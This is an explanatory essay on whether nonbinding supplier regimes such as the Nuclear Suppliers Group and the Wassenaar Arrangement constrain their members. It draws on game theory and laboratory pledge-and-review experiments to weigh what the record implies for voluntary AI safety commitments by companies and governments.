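# Whether Nonbinding International Regimes Constrain Their Members, and What That Implies for AI Safety Commitments

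## What nonbinding supplier regimes are and why AI commitments are compared with them

A supplier regime is an informal group of exporting states that agree on common lists and rules for sensitive exports and apply them through national law. The four current regimes are the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), the Australia Group, the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) and the Wassenaar Arrangement. None is based on a treaty, so the NSG uses the term "participating governments" rather than "members." A government that joins a regime makes a nonbinding commitment, a public undertaking that creates no legal duty, so breaking it carries no legal penalty.

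Much of what companies and governments have promised about the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) has the same form. The supplier regimes have a far longer record, going back to 1975, which offers a way to find out whether such promises change the behavior of those who make them. How far the comparison holds is disputed, and the arguments are hard to follow without knowing how the regimes work.

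### The four regimes

An export control that only one country applies tends to fail. *Export Controls—International Coordination*, a report for the US Congress (Casey 2023), gives two reasons for countries to act jointly. If one country refuses a sale alone, the buyer may find the same goods elsewhere, and the refusal puts that country's own exporters at a disadvantage. During the Cold War, the United States and its allies coordinated controls on the Soviet bloc through a largely secret committee, COCOM. The four present regimes publish their control lists and name no target country.

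The membership counts below for the nuclear and missile groups are the groups' own. The NSG's count comes from *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026), which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the body that inspects civilian nuclear programs, circulated in May. The MTCR's comes from its website. *The multilateral export control regimes*, by Brockmann and Héau, gives figures for the other two as of the end of 2023.

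| Regime | Began | What prompted it | Participants | What it controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | 1975 | India's nuclear test of 1974 | 48 | Nuclear material, reactors, enrichment and reprocessing plant; related industrial goods |
| Australia Group | 1985 | A UN finding in 1984 that Western supplies had gone into chemical weapons used in the Iran–Iraq War | 43, including the European Union | Chemical precursors, pathogens, toxins and the equipment to make or handle them |
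| Missile Technology Control Regime | 1987 | Concern among the G7 countries about missiles able to carry nuclear warheads | 35 | Rockets, cruise missiles and drones, with their parts and technology |
| Wassenaar Arrangement | 1996 | The end of the Cold War and of COCOM | 42 | Conventional arms and civilian goods with military uses |

India's test showed that a country could use nuclear technology supplied for peaceful purposes to make a bomb. Seven supplier states, including the United States and the Soviet Union, met in London the next year, and the group published its first guidelines in 1978. It then lay dormant until 1991, when Iraq's secret weapons program prompted its members to revive it. *Nuclear Suppliers Group*, a profile by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), describes how Iraq, a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), had pursued the program largely by buying dual-use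 goods, which have both civilian and military uses and which the guidelines did not cover. In 1992 the members added a second list with 67 categories of such goods. They also agreed to sell specifically nuclear items only to the five recognized nuclear powers and to countries that accept IAEA inspection of all their nuclear activities. They exempted India from this condition in 2008.

The MTCR divides its control list into two categories by danger. Category I holds complete rockets and drones able to carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometers, along with their major subsystems. Members agree to presume that any such export should be refused, whatever its purpose, and never to export the factories that make these items. Category II holds lesser missiles and components, which each government judges case by case. Wassenaar has the looser aim of preventing "destabilising accumulations" of weapons.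 Its members pursue this largely by telling one another which sales they have made or refused.

### From a common list to a refused sale

Dipropylamine is a chemical with civilian uses that can also be used to make chemical weapons. In June 2023, the Australia Group's members agreed at their annual meeting in Paris to add it to their common list of precursors (Brockmann and Héau). That decision placed no duty on any company. US law changed eighteen months later, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (2024), which licenses exports, amended its regulations to match the group's decisions, effective December 23, 2024. *Export controls on chemicals and biological agents updated*, a summary by the trade-law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, lists dipropylamine among the new controls.

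Suppose a foreign trading company orders several tonnes of it from an American manufacturer, which applies for a license. Under the Australia Group's *Guidelines for Transfers of Sensitive Chemical or Biological Items* (2015), officials consider the recipient country's chemical activities, the plausibility of the stated use, the role of brokers, and any earlier refusal to the same buyer. They should deny the application if they judge that the buyer intends the chemical for a weapons program or that there is a significant risk of diversion. Suppose they deny it.

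The United States then sends the other members a denial notification, a report that it has refused this particular export. The Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) at a Glance* gives the purpose of the same practice in the nuclear group: to stop a buyer from putting one request to several suppliers and getting different answers. (The scheme depends on members sending the notices promptly, and official audits have found that many do not.)

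Next the trading company tries a German manufacturer. Under the no-undercut rule, Germany may license an export "essentially identical" to the refused one only after consulting the United States. That term covers only the same chemical going to the same consignee, so as worded it excludes an order through a different front company. After consulting, Germany can approve the sale even if the United States objects, because the guidelines leave the decision to the "sole and sovereign judgment" of each government.

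The MTCR has a no-undercut rule of the same kind, and the NSG adopted one for dual-use goods in 1992. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation points out that Wassenaar has no such rule, although its predecessor did. Under the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Basic Documents* (2015), one member's refusal does not oblige the others to refuse. A member that approves a sale another has refused within the past three years only has to report the approval, and only for goods on the more sensitive lists. The report is due preferably within 30 days and at the latest within 60, so it may well arrive after the goods.

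Lists also leave gaps, as Iraq's purchases showed, and catch-all controls are meant to narrow them. These controls require a license even for an unlisted item if the government has told the exporter that the item may be for a weapons program, and an exporter who knows of such a purpose must report it. The MTCR's members made catch-all controls a requirement in 2003, and the NSG's members adopted them in 2004. The Australia Group has them too, but its no-undercut rule does not cover catch-all refusals. If one member refuses a buyer an unlisted item on suspicion, the buyer can therefore try another member, which has no duty to consult.

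### Consensus, national discretion and binding law

All four regimes decide by consensus, so a single member can block a new list entry or a new applicant. China led the opposition that has kept India out of the NSG. In June 2026 the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) reported that Russia had been vetoing additions to the control lists of the three regimes it belongs to (all but the Australia Group). Several large proposals have failed in Wassenaar since 2022, but members still discussed controls on quantum computers and semiconductors there, and some then adopted those controls nationally. SIPRI also describes a loss of interest by the US government, whose Commerce Department reportedly restricted staff travel to Wassenaar meetings in March 2025.

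Each government makes its own licensing decisions. The NSG does not decide on applications collectively, and it has neither a formal secretariat nor a general budget. The MTCR has no provisions for checking compliance, and members raise doubts about one another's conduct bilaterally.

The promises governments make to one another under these regimes are not legally binding, but domestic law makes the controls binding on companies. A chemical company that ships a listed precursor without a license faces penalties under its own country's statutes. If its government licenses a sale that the guidelines advise against, however, the government breaks no legal duty to the regime. The European Union bases its common export law on the regimes' lists. Since 2004, UN Security Council Resolution 1540 has also required every state, whether or not it belongs to a regime, to control exports related to nuclear,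 chemical and biological weapons.

### Compliance, constraint and the missing counterfactual

If a member of the MTCR refuses to sell a rocket engine to a country with a missile program, it has complied, because its behavior matches its commitment. But the commitment constrained it only if it would have made the sale had it never joined. A member that already regarded the buyer as an enemy would have refused anyway. Even a refusal that the commitment did cause may not slow the spread of missiles, if the buyer gets an equivalent engine from a supplier outside the regime.

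Claims about the regimes often shift from one of these to another. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Technology Control Regime* credits the regime with hindering missile programs in eight countries, including Argentina, Egypt, Iraq and South Africa. That is a claim about the spread of weapons, and it assumes that the suppliers would otherwise have sold. The NSG notes, in the document that the IAEA circulated, that almost all its members' refusals have concerned states with nuclear programs outside international inspection. Effective guidelines would produce that pattern, but so would suppliers' own unwillingness to arm such states.

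It is hard to tell whether a regime constrains its members, mainly because nobody can observe the same government, in the same year, outside the regime. Comparing members with nonmembers doesn't solve this problem because of how the regimes admit members. Wassenaar admits only states that already maintain effective export controls and nonproliferation policies, and the NSG looks for much the same in an applicant. This creates a selection effect, in which the states that join are those that already meant to behave as promised, so members would look well behaved even if membership did nothing.

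Comparing members with nonmembers can also understate a regime's effect. Nonmembers copy the control lists, and some formally declare that they will follow the guidelines, as Kazakhstan has for the MTCR and the Australia Group. Resolution 1540 also pushes all states toward similar controls. A regime that had changed conduct everywhere might therefore show only a small gap between members and nonmembers. In addition, the NSG keeps its meetings confidential, so outsiders will seldom hear of a sale that a quiet consultation stopped.

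### The comparison with AI

The AI commitments discussed here concern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. In company pledges, developers publicly commit, alone or together, to measures such as testing models before release. A safety framework is a company's published policy on which safeguards different model capabilities require. Government declarations are joint statements of aims or intentions that are not treaties.

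Discussions of how to govern AI draw mainly on the nuclear precedent, at least where catastrophic risk is concerned. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, strategy, institutions or safety regulation. Most of the institutional proposals draw on the IAEA or the NPT, and the historical studies focus on the failed postwar plans to put atomic energy under international control. The proposal closest to a supplier regime is O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" (2024), in which participating states would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits, and jointly restrict the supply of essential inputs to nonparticipating states.

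The supplier regimes still deserve attention. Few organizations can build a frontier model, and they depend on advanced chips whose supply chain is concentrated. Sastry and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, argue that this makes hardware a workable point of control, much as fissile material is. AI is also dual-use, and no world authority licenses it. Many of the reviewed authors doubt that an inspectorate like the IAEA could monitor software that changes so fast. Where formal verification looks out of reach, some of them turn to norms, transparency and confidence-building, which are largely what supplier regimes already provide.

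Software, however, can be copied freely. A state that refuses to sell a centrifuge keeps it from the buyer, but once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, later refusals make little difference. Sastry and colleagues concede that this has no direct nuclear parallel. The regimes have also long covered software and technical know-how, and the Australia Group's licensing experts gave particular attention to intangible transfers in 2023. But a licensing system needs an identifiable recipient to approve or refuse, and open publication has none.

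A second objection is that company pledges come from the firms themselves, while the supplier regimes' commitments come from states, which then compel their firms to comply. When an AI company issues a pledge or a safety framework, no law compels it to comply unless a legislature passes one. This is a strong reason not to apply the regimes' record directly to company promises. The objection is weaker for declarations by governments, which can pass laws to carry them out.

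Supplier regimes also change slowly compared with AI, whose capabilities change within months. The United States took a year and a half to add dipropylamine to its regulations after the chemical went on the common list, and the NSG spent three years, from 2010 to 2013, on a full review of its lists. Hatz finds that the literature also points to a lack of agreement about how dangerous AI is, whereas Hiroshima left little doubt about the danger of nuclear weapons.

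Hatz accepts these differences but still defends the analogy. Hatz argues that, besides supplying templates, it gives researchers concepts for describing rivalry and widens the range of proposals people will discuss, and that even a nuclear policy that would plainly fail for AI is instructive. This is a persuasive case for studying the nuclear record, but it gives no reason to expect the same results for AI. Ord is careful to note that history offers no direct counterfactuals, and Zaidi and Dafoe that there is only one case to learn from.

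For nonbinding promises, the most important similarity is in the incentives. A government that refuses a sale loses the business immediately, and a competitor may take it. A company that holds back a model is in much the same position. Evidence on how governments behaved under that pressure could be useful for AI even if export lists turned out to be useless for software.

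## Theories of why a promise without penalties could change behavior

Skeptics hold that a nonbinding promise to refuse profitable exports has no effect, because members will follow their self-interest with or without it. Game theorists call such promises cheap talk. *Long Cheap Talk* (Aumann and Hart, 2003) defines the term as conversation that binds nobody and does not directly affect what anyone gains or loses.

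Crawford and Sobel gave the standard analysis in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). In their model, a sender with private information sends a message to a receiver, who then makes a decision that affects them both. Suppose one supplier government has intelligence on how dangerous a buyer is, and wants the other suppliers to be somewhat stricter than they would choose to be. If it gave them an exact figure, they would suspect exaggeration and discount it. It can credibly convey only a broad category, such as "high risk," and the further its interests are from theirs, the less they can learn from its messages. According to *Cheap Talk* (2024), a set of MIT OpenCourseWare lecture slides, the sender can reveal everything when both sides' interests are identical, but its messages convey no information when those interests are directly opposed.

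A government's promise of restraint is informative only to the extent that the government already has reason to be truthful. Promises can still be useful within that limit.

### When announcing a list is enough

Columbia University's *Cheap Talk*, another set of lecture slides, works through a joint hunt that fails unless everybody takes part. Each hunter privately knows what taking part would cost. They vote beforehand on whether to go, and nobody gains by lying, because a hunter who wants to go has no reason to vote no and one who would rather stay home has no reason to vote yes. The vote costs nothing and still settles the matter. (It works only if people expect it to. If everybody ignores the votes, nobody has a reason to take them seriously.)

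Two suppliers that both fear a buyer's missile program may face similar incentives. Suppose each earns 3 a year if both hold back, counting security as well as money, and 1 a year if both sell. If only one sells, it earns 2 and the other earns nothing. Neither wants to sell as long as it expects the other to refuse. They face a coordination problem, and a shared list of what each will refuse to sell may be enough to solve it.

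If the lone seller earns 5 instead of 2, each supplier does better by selling, whatever the other does. It earns 5 rather than 3 if the other holds back, and 1 rather than nothing if the other sells. Both therefore sell and earn 1, although both would have earned 3 by holding back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and publishing a list does not help because a supplier that intends to cheat would sign it too.

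### What repetition adds

Suppliers deal with one another year after year, however, so one that cheats today can lose the others' cooperation later. The political scientist Dai writes that this model, the repeated prisoner's dilemma, has shaped most work on international institutions since the mid-1980s, but complains that researchers have said little about how institutions supply the information the model requires.

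Suppose that a lost order looks much like weak demand, so the honest supplier discovers a secret sale in any given year only with probability p. Once it does, it starts selling too, and restraint ends for good. How much a supplier cares about the future is its discount factor, δ, which is the value today of 1 received next year. Cheating for a year gains it 5 − 3 = 2. Discovery would then cost it 3 − 1 = 2 in every later year, and that stream of losses is worth 2δ/(1 − δ) today. The supplier therefore holds back if

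2 ≤ p × 2δ/(1 − δ).

Dividing by 2 and multiplying by 1 − δ gives 1 − δ ≤ pδ, or δ ≥ 1/(1 + p). The same condition applies to a supplier that plans to keep cheating until someone notices. The supplier does not cheat as long as the yearly rate at which it discounts the future is no higher than the yearly chance of discovery.

| Chance of discovery in a year | Lowest discount factor that sustains restraint | The same, if a secret sale earns 13 instead of 5 | Years of lost restraint needed to deter a supplier with a discount factor of 0.95 (secret sale earns 5) |
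|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.83 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.91 | 3 |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 15 |

Information sharing raises p, the chance that members learn of a secret sale. If they learn of half of all secret sales instead of a tenth, restraint holds even among fairly impatient suppliers, without any legal penalty. Robert Keohane argued more generally in a 1982 article, reprinted in Simmons and Steinberg's *International Law and International Relations* (2006), that governments want regimes partly because regimes provide information and make agreements easier to reach. But in the example, the information matters only because the honest supplier acts on it.

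A government's discount factor, δ, is lower if it cares little about the years after the next election or doubts that the arrangement will last. A supplier with a discount factor of 0.95 will hold back if the chance of discovery is at least about 5 percent. If it also sees a 10 percent chance each year that the regime will collapse regardless of what the supplier does, its effective discount factor falls to 0.855, and the chance of discovery has to be at least about 17 percent.

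A decisive lead is more damaging than either. The third column shows that a larger one-time prize makes restraint much harder to sustain, even when discovery is certain. If the prize also protects the winner from its rival's response, discovery does it no harm, and no amount of patience will make it hold back. A single sale of centrifuges is unlikely to protect a supplier this way. But a company that expected to secure a market permanently by releasing an AI model first would expect that protection, so more transparency would not restrain it.

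It is also doubtful that restraint would end for good. Downs and Jones (2002), in *Reputation, Compliance, and International Law*, note that few if any governments have ever responded to a violation by scrapping a treaty and refusing to make a similar one. They imagine oil producers who have threatened to punish any overproduction with unlimited competition forever. After some years, the violator points out that it has already lost more than it gained and that continuing will only hurt everyone. The others have every reason to agree, so the original threat was never believable. Downs and Jones think it matters more that every member expects to be under pressure to defect at some point, and so prefers penalties light enough to bear. Detection matters even more when punishments are shorter. In the example, two or three years of lost restraint deter a patient supplier that is likely to be found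 out, but it takes fifteen years to deter one with a 10 percent chance of discovery.

Retaliation in kind is even stranger in a supplier regime. To punish a member that sold missile parts to a dangerous buyer, the others would have to sell to dangerous buyers themselves, which would hurt them and every other member that had kept its word. If anything deters cheating in these groups, it is probably not the threat of retaliation in kind.

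### Reputation, and how far it travels

Reputation is the usual explanation, because partners can distrust a government without resuming any sales themselves. The legal scholar Andrew Guzman treats reputation as central to explaining why states obey international law. As Brewster summarizes the theory, only states with good reputations get the benefits of cooperation, and a state that makes a legal commitment offers its reputation as collateral. A nonbinding promise presumably puts less of that reputation at stake, but a government that breaks one still shows its partners that they cannot rely on it.

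Guzman's other two forces are reciprocity and retaliation. *Reputational Capital and the International Criminal Court* (2008), an Opinio Juris blog post on Guzman's book, objects that none of the three forces really applies to certain treaties with many parties, such as the one that created that court. Supplier regimes also have many members, and reciprocity does little there for the reasons just given, so Guzman's explanation has to rely heavily on reputation.

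Downs and Jones doubt that reputation constrains states as much as the traditional view implies. On that view, a state has one reputation, so breaking any agreement damages its standing in all of them. They point out that the same state often keeps some agreements much better than others, and that its partners would be foolish to ignore this. Their analogy is a teenager who claims to be an expert programmer and makes a mess of your website. If you have known him since childhood and he has always done his chores well, you will not let him teach your daughter programming, but you will still let him look after your house.

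On their account, governments trust a violator less in another agreement only if the same kinds of pressure affect how hard it is to comply with both, and the violator values that agreement no more than the one it broke. The United States had fallen behind on its United Nations dues while paying its NATO bills, and NATO officials did not worry. By this logic, governments might trust a member that broke its MTCR commitments less in the NSG, where similar commercial and security pressures apply, but hardly less in a fisheries agreement.

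They conclude from the second condition that reputation gives the most support to the agreements states already value most, and the least to those that bring a member few benefits, which are also the ones it would most readily abandon. They expect reputation to work better in trade and security than in environmental protection or human rights, which is mildly encouraging for export controls. New states, and states with new governments, should be more careful than others because they have no record yet.

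Downs and Jones also distinguish reputation from coercion. If the United States threatens to block a country from joining a trade body because of its human rights record, it is trying to change that country's conduct and has not concluded that the country will cheat on trade. So when a government stops a sale under threat of American sanctions, reputation may have played no part.

Reputational damage also depends on how others interpret the breach. Nearly all governments that break international rules offer some justification, and Morse and Pratt (2019) argue that governments choose their excuses to limit the damage. Excuses are easy to find in supplier regimes because a government can correctly say that the guidelines leave each decision to its own judgment.

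### Why governments choose informality

Governments often choose a weaker promise even though a binding one may put more at stake, partly because legal force is only one of the things that can make an arrangement strong. An article from 2000 that Simmons and Steinberg reprint measures arrangements by obligation (whether states are legally bound), precision (whether the rules are clear) and delegation (whether third parties can interpret and apply them). International lawyers call an arrangement hard law when all three are high, or at least obligation and delegation, and soft law when some are weak. Supplier regimes have no legal obligation and almost no delegation, but their control lists are more precise than many treaties.

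Lipson (1991), in *Why Are Some International Agreements Informal?*, gives practical reasons to leave out binding obligations. Governments can reach an informal agreement quickly and quietly, avoid a fight over ratification, and change the terms later. Such agreements can cover major issues, as the bargain that ended the Cuban missile crisis did. Governments also give up less sovereignty and can compromise more easily when they disagree or are unsure about the future. These advantages matter for technical lists that need frequent revision. But Lipson adds that governments also choose informal agreements because they are easier to renounce, and that the promises in them are less visible and more equivocal.

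Guzman argues that governments that expect some violations may rationally choose weaker terms, because international penalties destroy value. A company that breaks a domestic contract pays damages to the injured party, but when a state loses its reputation, no one is compensated. Stronger commitments deter more violations, but they also increase the value destroyed by each violation that still happens.

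These explanations assume that informality suits all the members. Roger (2016), in *Preferences Power and the Emergence of Informal Intergovernmental Organizations*, allows that members may disagree about it. Some governments face domestic opposition that rules out a treaty, and some negotiators prefer informality because it leaves them under less domestic control. When states' preferences differ, the more powerful states may get the form they want.

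The lack of a treaty therefore doesn't show that the members were insincere, but their reasons for avoiding one suggest how they will behave later. A group that wanted to save time should behave much as if it had signed a treaty, while a group whose members wanted an easy way out will probably abandon the promise once keeping it becomes burdensome.

Scholars disagree about whether adding penalties would help. Brewster (2013) describes the conventional view that formal dispute settlement makes a breach more damaging to a state's reputation. But Scott and Stephan, in *Self-Enforcing International Agreements and the Limits of Coercion*, explore the possibility that outside coercion weakens the parties' own willingness to cooperate. Their evidence comes from studies of contracts between individuals, so it is suggestive at best for governments.

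### Routine compliance or shallow promises

The explanations so far assume that a government weighs each promise against its interests. Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, reject this starting point. They assume instead that states generally tend to comply, and they acknowledge that this is an assumption. They argue that no statistic could prove it, because nobody could say how to count Iraq's respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait.

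They give three reasons for the assumption. First, recalculating costs and benefits takes officials' time, so bureaucracies follow an existing rule unless someone makes a strong case against it. Second, long negotiations lead governments to revise their view of their own interests, and the final text reflects those revised views. Third, states feel obliged to obey the law. This last reason is weaker for nonbinding regimes, but the first two still apply well, particularly once a member has written the common list into its own regulations and licensing officers apply it every day.

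On this "managerial" view, most failures to comply have innocent causes, such as unclear language, lack of capacity, or the time that large changes take. Four years after governments signed the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, only about half the members had fully met its reporting requirement. Most of the others were developing countries that needed technical help to do so. Chayes and Chayes also cite Iraq's nuclear program, which drew on suppliers in the United States and West Germany, where they presume that the will and ability to control exports were about as high as anywhere. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the export guidelines did not then cover dual-use goods. For those goods, the suppliers' governments had broken no commitment that better administration could have helped them keep.

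On this view, some noncompliance is tolerable, just as American police tolerate drivers who exceed the speed limit by ten miles an hour. The Soviet Union built a large radar at Krasnoyarsk that clearly breached the 1972 treaty on missile defenses. The United States protested for years but never seriously considered withdrawing, and the Soviets eventually admitted the breach and agreed to remove the radar. The managerial remedies are consultation, technical assistance and transparency, with little role for punishment.

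Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, accept that compliance is high but reject the conclusion that enforcement is unnecessary. They describe a school board member who cuts an orchestra's rehearsals by 75 percent, counts very few wrong notes at its concerts, and decides that rehearsals are useless without checking whether the orchestra switched to easier music. Governments also choose their commitments, and they seldom spend years negotiating ones they expect to break, so high compliance may reflect easy commitments.

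The board member failed to measure the equivalent of depth, which is how far a commitment asks its members to depart from what they would otherwise do. Downs and colleagues show why depth matters with a model of two countries that each begin with a 100 percent tariff. As the agreed cuts get larger, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits of the treaty. With a discount factor of 0.95, the threat of two periods of retaliation can support a cut of 5 percent, but even permanent retaliation cannot support a cut of more than about 37 percent. So if governments are unwilling to punish, they can comply perfectly only with shallow agreements.

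Their historical evidence mostly supports the same conclusion. The limits from the second round of US–Soviet strategic arms talks still allowed each side to increase its nuclear weapons by 50 to 70 percent. Trade rules became more demanding at the same time as their enforcement became stronger. International rules against oil discharges from tankers, which managerial writers had cited in support of their own view, had little success from 1954 to 1978. Compliance became almost perfect after regulators required special ballast tanks and states could bar or detain ships without the right certificate, at a cost to the owner of about $20,000 a day.

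Three arms control treaties from the end of the Cold War made deep cuts with no provision for enforcement. These are awkward cases for Downs and colleagues, who reply that the cuts may look deeper than they were, because the Soviet system that would otherwise have kept the weapons was disappearing. That reply is less convincing for the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, signed in 1987, four years before the Soviet Union broke up. Downs and colleagues also concede that new technology, shifting prices and new ideas have produced more cooperation than enforcement and dispute resolution combined. They show that a high compliance rate is poor evidence that a promise constrained anyone, but not that unenforced promises never do so.

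Downs and colleagues suggest that a group might admit only states that will seldom need to defect, and so be able to agree on deeper commitments. They say they do not know whether the trade-off between wide membership and deep commitments is real. The suggestion bears directly on supplier regimes, which screen applicants. If it is right, the selection effect from screening could also be part of how these regimes work.

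### What each theory predicts

| Theory | When members should keep the promise | What should follow a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Coordination | When they want to refuse as long as others do | Little, since few have reason to cheat |
| Repeated game | When cheating is easy to detect and the prize is modest | Other members start selling too, at least for a time |
| Reputation | When partners in similar agreements can see what they do | Partners rely less on the violator in those agreements |
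| Managerial | When the rules are clear and officials have the means to apply them | Consultation and assistance, then better conduct |
| Shallow commitments | When refusing costs them little | Often nothing, so breaches multiply if the rules become more demanding |

A high rate of compliance is consistent with every theory in the table, so it cannot show which one is right. A better test is how members behave when refusing a sale becomes more expensive. Suppose a member's arms industry loses its home market and needs foreign buyers. The managerial theory gives no particular reason to expect more violations, provided the rules and the licensing staff stay the same. If the commitment was shallow, however, we would expect the member to start approving doubtful sales or press for looser rules.

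Both the repeated-game theory and the managerial view predict that better information will improve conduct, the first because it deters cheating and the second because it clears up misunderstandings, so improvement alone doesn't show which theory is right. They differ when members learn of violations but never respond, because the repeated game then gives no reason for restraint to last. It also matters whether a government behaved differently before it joined, which statistical studies have tried to establish. Laboratory experiments can fix the payoffs in advance, which nobody can do with a real government.

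Reporting is another way to test the managerial explanation. The explanation is more plausible if late and missing denial notifications come mostly from members with small, overstretched licensing offices, and less plausible if they come from well-staffed governments with a lot to sell.

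## Laboratory and survey experiments on pledges and review

Under pledge and review, each party sets its own target, and the others then comment on targets and results. The 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change works this way and has no penalties for missing a target, so experimenters mostly use it as their model. Laboratory experiments avoid the self-selection that biases comparisons between members and nonmembers of a supplier regime, because the experimenter decides which groups get a review.

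### Pledges that nobody has to keep

Barrett and Dannenberg (2016), in *An Experimental Investigation into ‘Pledge and Review’ in Climate Negotiations*, put 195 students at the University of Magdeburg into groups of five. Each student held 5 chips worth €0.10 each and 15 worth €1 each, and could keep them or give them to the group. If the group gave 50 or fewer of its 100 chips, every member lost €20. Each chip beyond 50 cut the chance of that loss by 2 percentage points. Beyond that threshold, giving a €1 chip was worth €0.45 to every player, or €2.25 to the group. Each player therefore did best by giving nothing, even though the group did best if everyone gave everything.

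Each group first chose a joint target. The players then announced individual pledges and contributed in two stages, seeing everyone's figures as they went. The target and the pledges were nonbinding. In three of the four versions, the players also graded one another on the German school scale of 1 to 6, before contributing, halfway through, or at the end. The grades had no effect on earnings.

In two of the three versions with grading, players proposed targets about 13 chips higher than the 79 they proposed without review, and pledges rose somewhat too. Contributions changed much less. The largest increase in contributions, 19 percent, came when the grading followed the last contribution, but it was not statistically significant (P = 0.112). An effect of that size would matter, since the average chance of losing the €20 was 62 percent in that version and 84 percent without review. But there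 were only nine or ten groups per version, too few to distinguish such an effect reliably from chance.

Grading had no direct effect on contributions. Any effect it had came through expectations. Players with higher targets pledged more, larger pledges led the others to expect more, and players who expected more contributed more. Players who pledged little almost always contributed little, but those who pledged a lot did not always contribute a lot. Before anyone had contributed, graders rewarded large pledges. At the end, they gave worse marks to players who had pledged a lot, because many of them had contributed less than they pledged.

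The students played for money only once, so they had no later dealings with one another to protect. That rules out retaliation and most of what theorists mean by reputation, leaving little motive beyond the wish to look good to four anonymous strangers. Peer review probably had less chance of working here than it does among governments that meet every year.

### Pledges that take effect once accepted

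Lippert and Tremewan (2021), in *Pledge-and-review in the laboratory*, got a better result from a procedure with the same name. Their 310 participants at the University of Auckland played 20 rounds in pairs, with random changes of partner. Each player had 12 units per round, and every unit contributed paid 0.75 to each player. In the ordinary version, players contributed without making pledges. In the other three, they made pledges, saw both pledges and then voted. If both voted yes, the pledges automatically became contributions. If either voted no, nobody contributed and each player received a fallback payment. The fallback payment was 12 in one version and either 6 or 18, at random, in the other two.

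With a fallback of 12, contributions averaged 5.5, compared with 2.6 in the ordinary game, and they held up over the 20 rounds. Average payoffs were about 10 percent higher in all three versions with a vote.

However, the payoff figure makes the two versions with random fallbacks look more successful than they were. Players in those versions who pledged nothing and voted for whatever paid them more would have averaged 13.5, because pairs with two high fallbacks could take 18 each. Players in the ordinary game earned about 13.3. Contributions in the random-fallback versions were not reliably higher than in the ordinary game, so the evidence that review increased cooperation comes mainly from the version with the fixed fallback.

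The vote probably accounts for much of the difference from Magdeburg. Suppose you pledge all 12 units and your partner pledges 6. If you accept, you end up with 13.5 and your partner with 19.5. If you reject, you both get 12, so rejecting costs you 1.5 and your partner 7.5. A partner who expects you to reject has good reason to pledge more. You also risk nothing by pledging high, because your pledge binds you only if you have accepted your partner's. In Magdeburg, a player who trusted the others' pledges could lose money, and the only penalty for free riding was a bad grade.

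Members of a supplier regime are closer to the participants in the Magdeburg experiment, because they can object to another member's sale but can't veto it. But the two experiments also differ in group size and number of rounds, so comparing them does not show how much the binding vote mattered.

### One common promise or several separate ones

*Focusing climate negotiations on a uniform common commitment can promote cooperation* (Schmidt and Ockenfels, 2021) provides a cleaner test because it varied enforcement and kept the rest of the game the same. The 500 participants in Munich played in groups of four. In the main versions, players differed in how much money they had and how much they gained from a common project. Before investing, they had three minutes to negotiate in one of three ways. With separate commitments, each player chose only their own commitment. With a tailored agreement,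 the group had to agree unanimously on a list of individual contributions. With a uniform commitment, each player proposed one minimum for everybody, and the lowest proposal applied to all who took part.

| What the group negotiated | Promised, without enforcement | Invested, without enforcement | Promised, with enforcement | Invested, with enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate commitments | 65 | 34 | 40 | 45 |
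| Tailored agreement | 25 | 34 | 33 | 48 |
| Uniform commitment | 78 | 52 | 73 | 83 |

When players made separate, nonbinding commitments, they promised 65% of the investment that would have been best for the group and delivered 34%. When the separate commitments were binding, players promised less but invested 11 percentage points more. Making the uniform commitment binding raised investment by 31 points. Even when it was nonbinding, the uniform commitment led to more investment than binding separate commitments did.

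A player who raises a separate pledge bears the cost alone. Under the uniform rule, a player can safely propose a higher minimum, because it applies only if everyone else proposes at least as much. Tailored agreements did poorly mainly because groups often failed to reach one. When agreements were enforceable, only 43 percent of negotiations over tailored agreements succeeded.

A regime's common control list is roughly a uniform commitment, while AI companies make separate commitments by each writing their own safety framework. If the Munich result carries over, companies would restrain themselves more under a shared minimum, even an unenforced one. But the lowest proposal sets that minimum, so one unwilling participant can lower everyone's commitment, much as one member can block a new list entry in a regime that works by consensus. Schmidt and Ockenfels see the same danger in climate talks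 among 192 countries and suggest starting with a smaller club. Their experiment had no version without negotiations, so it does not show how much better an unenforced promise is than none.

### High compliance with easy pledges

Del Ponte, Masiliūnas and Lim (2025), in *Decentralized voluntary agreements do not reduce emissions in a climate change experiment*, tested penalties, which the Magdeburg game lacked, on 371 participants from the National University of Singapore. Groups of three played 18 rounds online. Each player chose how much to produce, from 0 to 40 units, and earned 12 per unit unless a disaster wiped out the round's earnings. The chance of disaster was the group's total production divided by 100, then squared, so a total of 60 units meant a 36 percent risk. Selfish players would produce 25.8 units each, while 19.2 each would be best for the group.

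After three ordinary rounds, some groups continued as before, some made pledges, and some made pledges with a penalty of 8 for every unit over the pledge. Players set their own limits, voted on them by majority, and then decided individually whether to join. Half of the six versions added peer evaluation, in which players moved reputation points between the other two members of their group. The player with the most points at the end had a tree planted in their name in Indonesia.

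None of this reduced production, which averaged 23.5 units in the ordinary game and between 23.2 and 24.0 in the other versions. Yet players who joined an agreement kept their pledges at least 90 percent of the time, and 98 percent of the time with penalties alone. They did so by pledging very little. The average limit was above 25 units, and depending on the version, only 13 to 33 percent of pledges were below what the same player had produced in the first three rounds. This is the shallow compliance that Downs and colleagues warned of. Penalties did not help because players could avoid them by pledging little or staying out.

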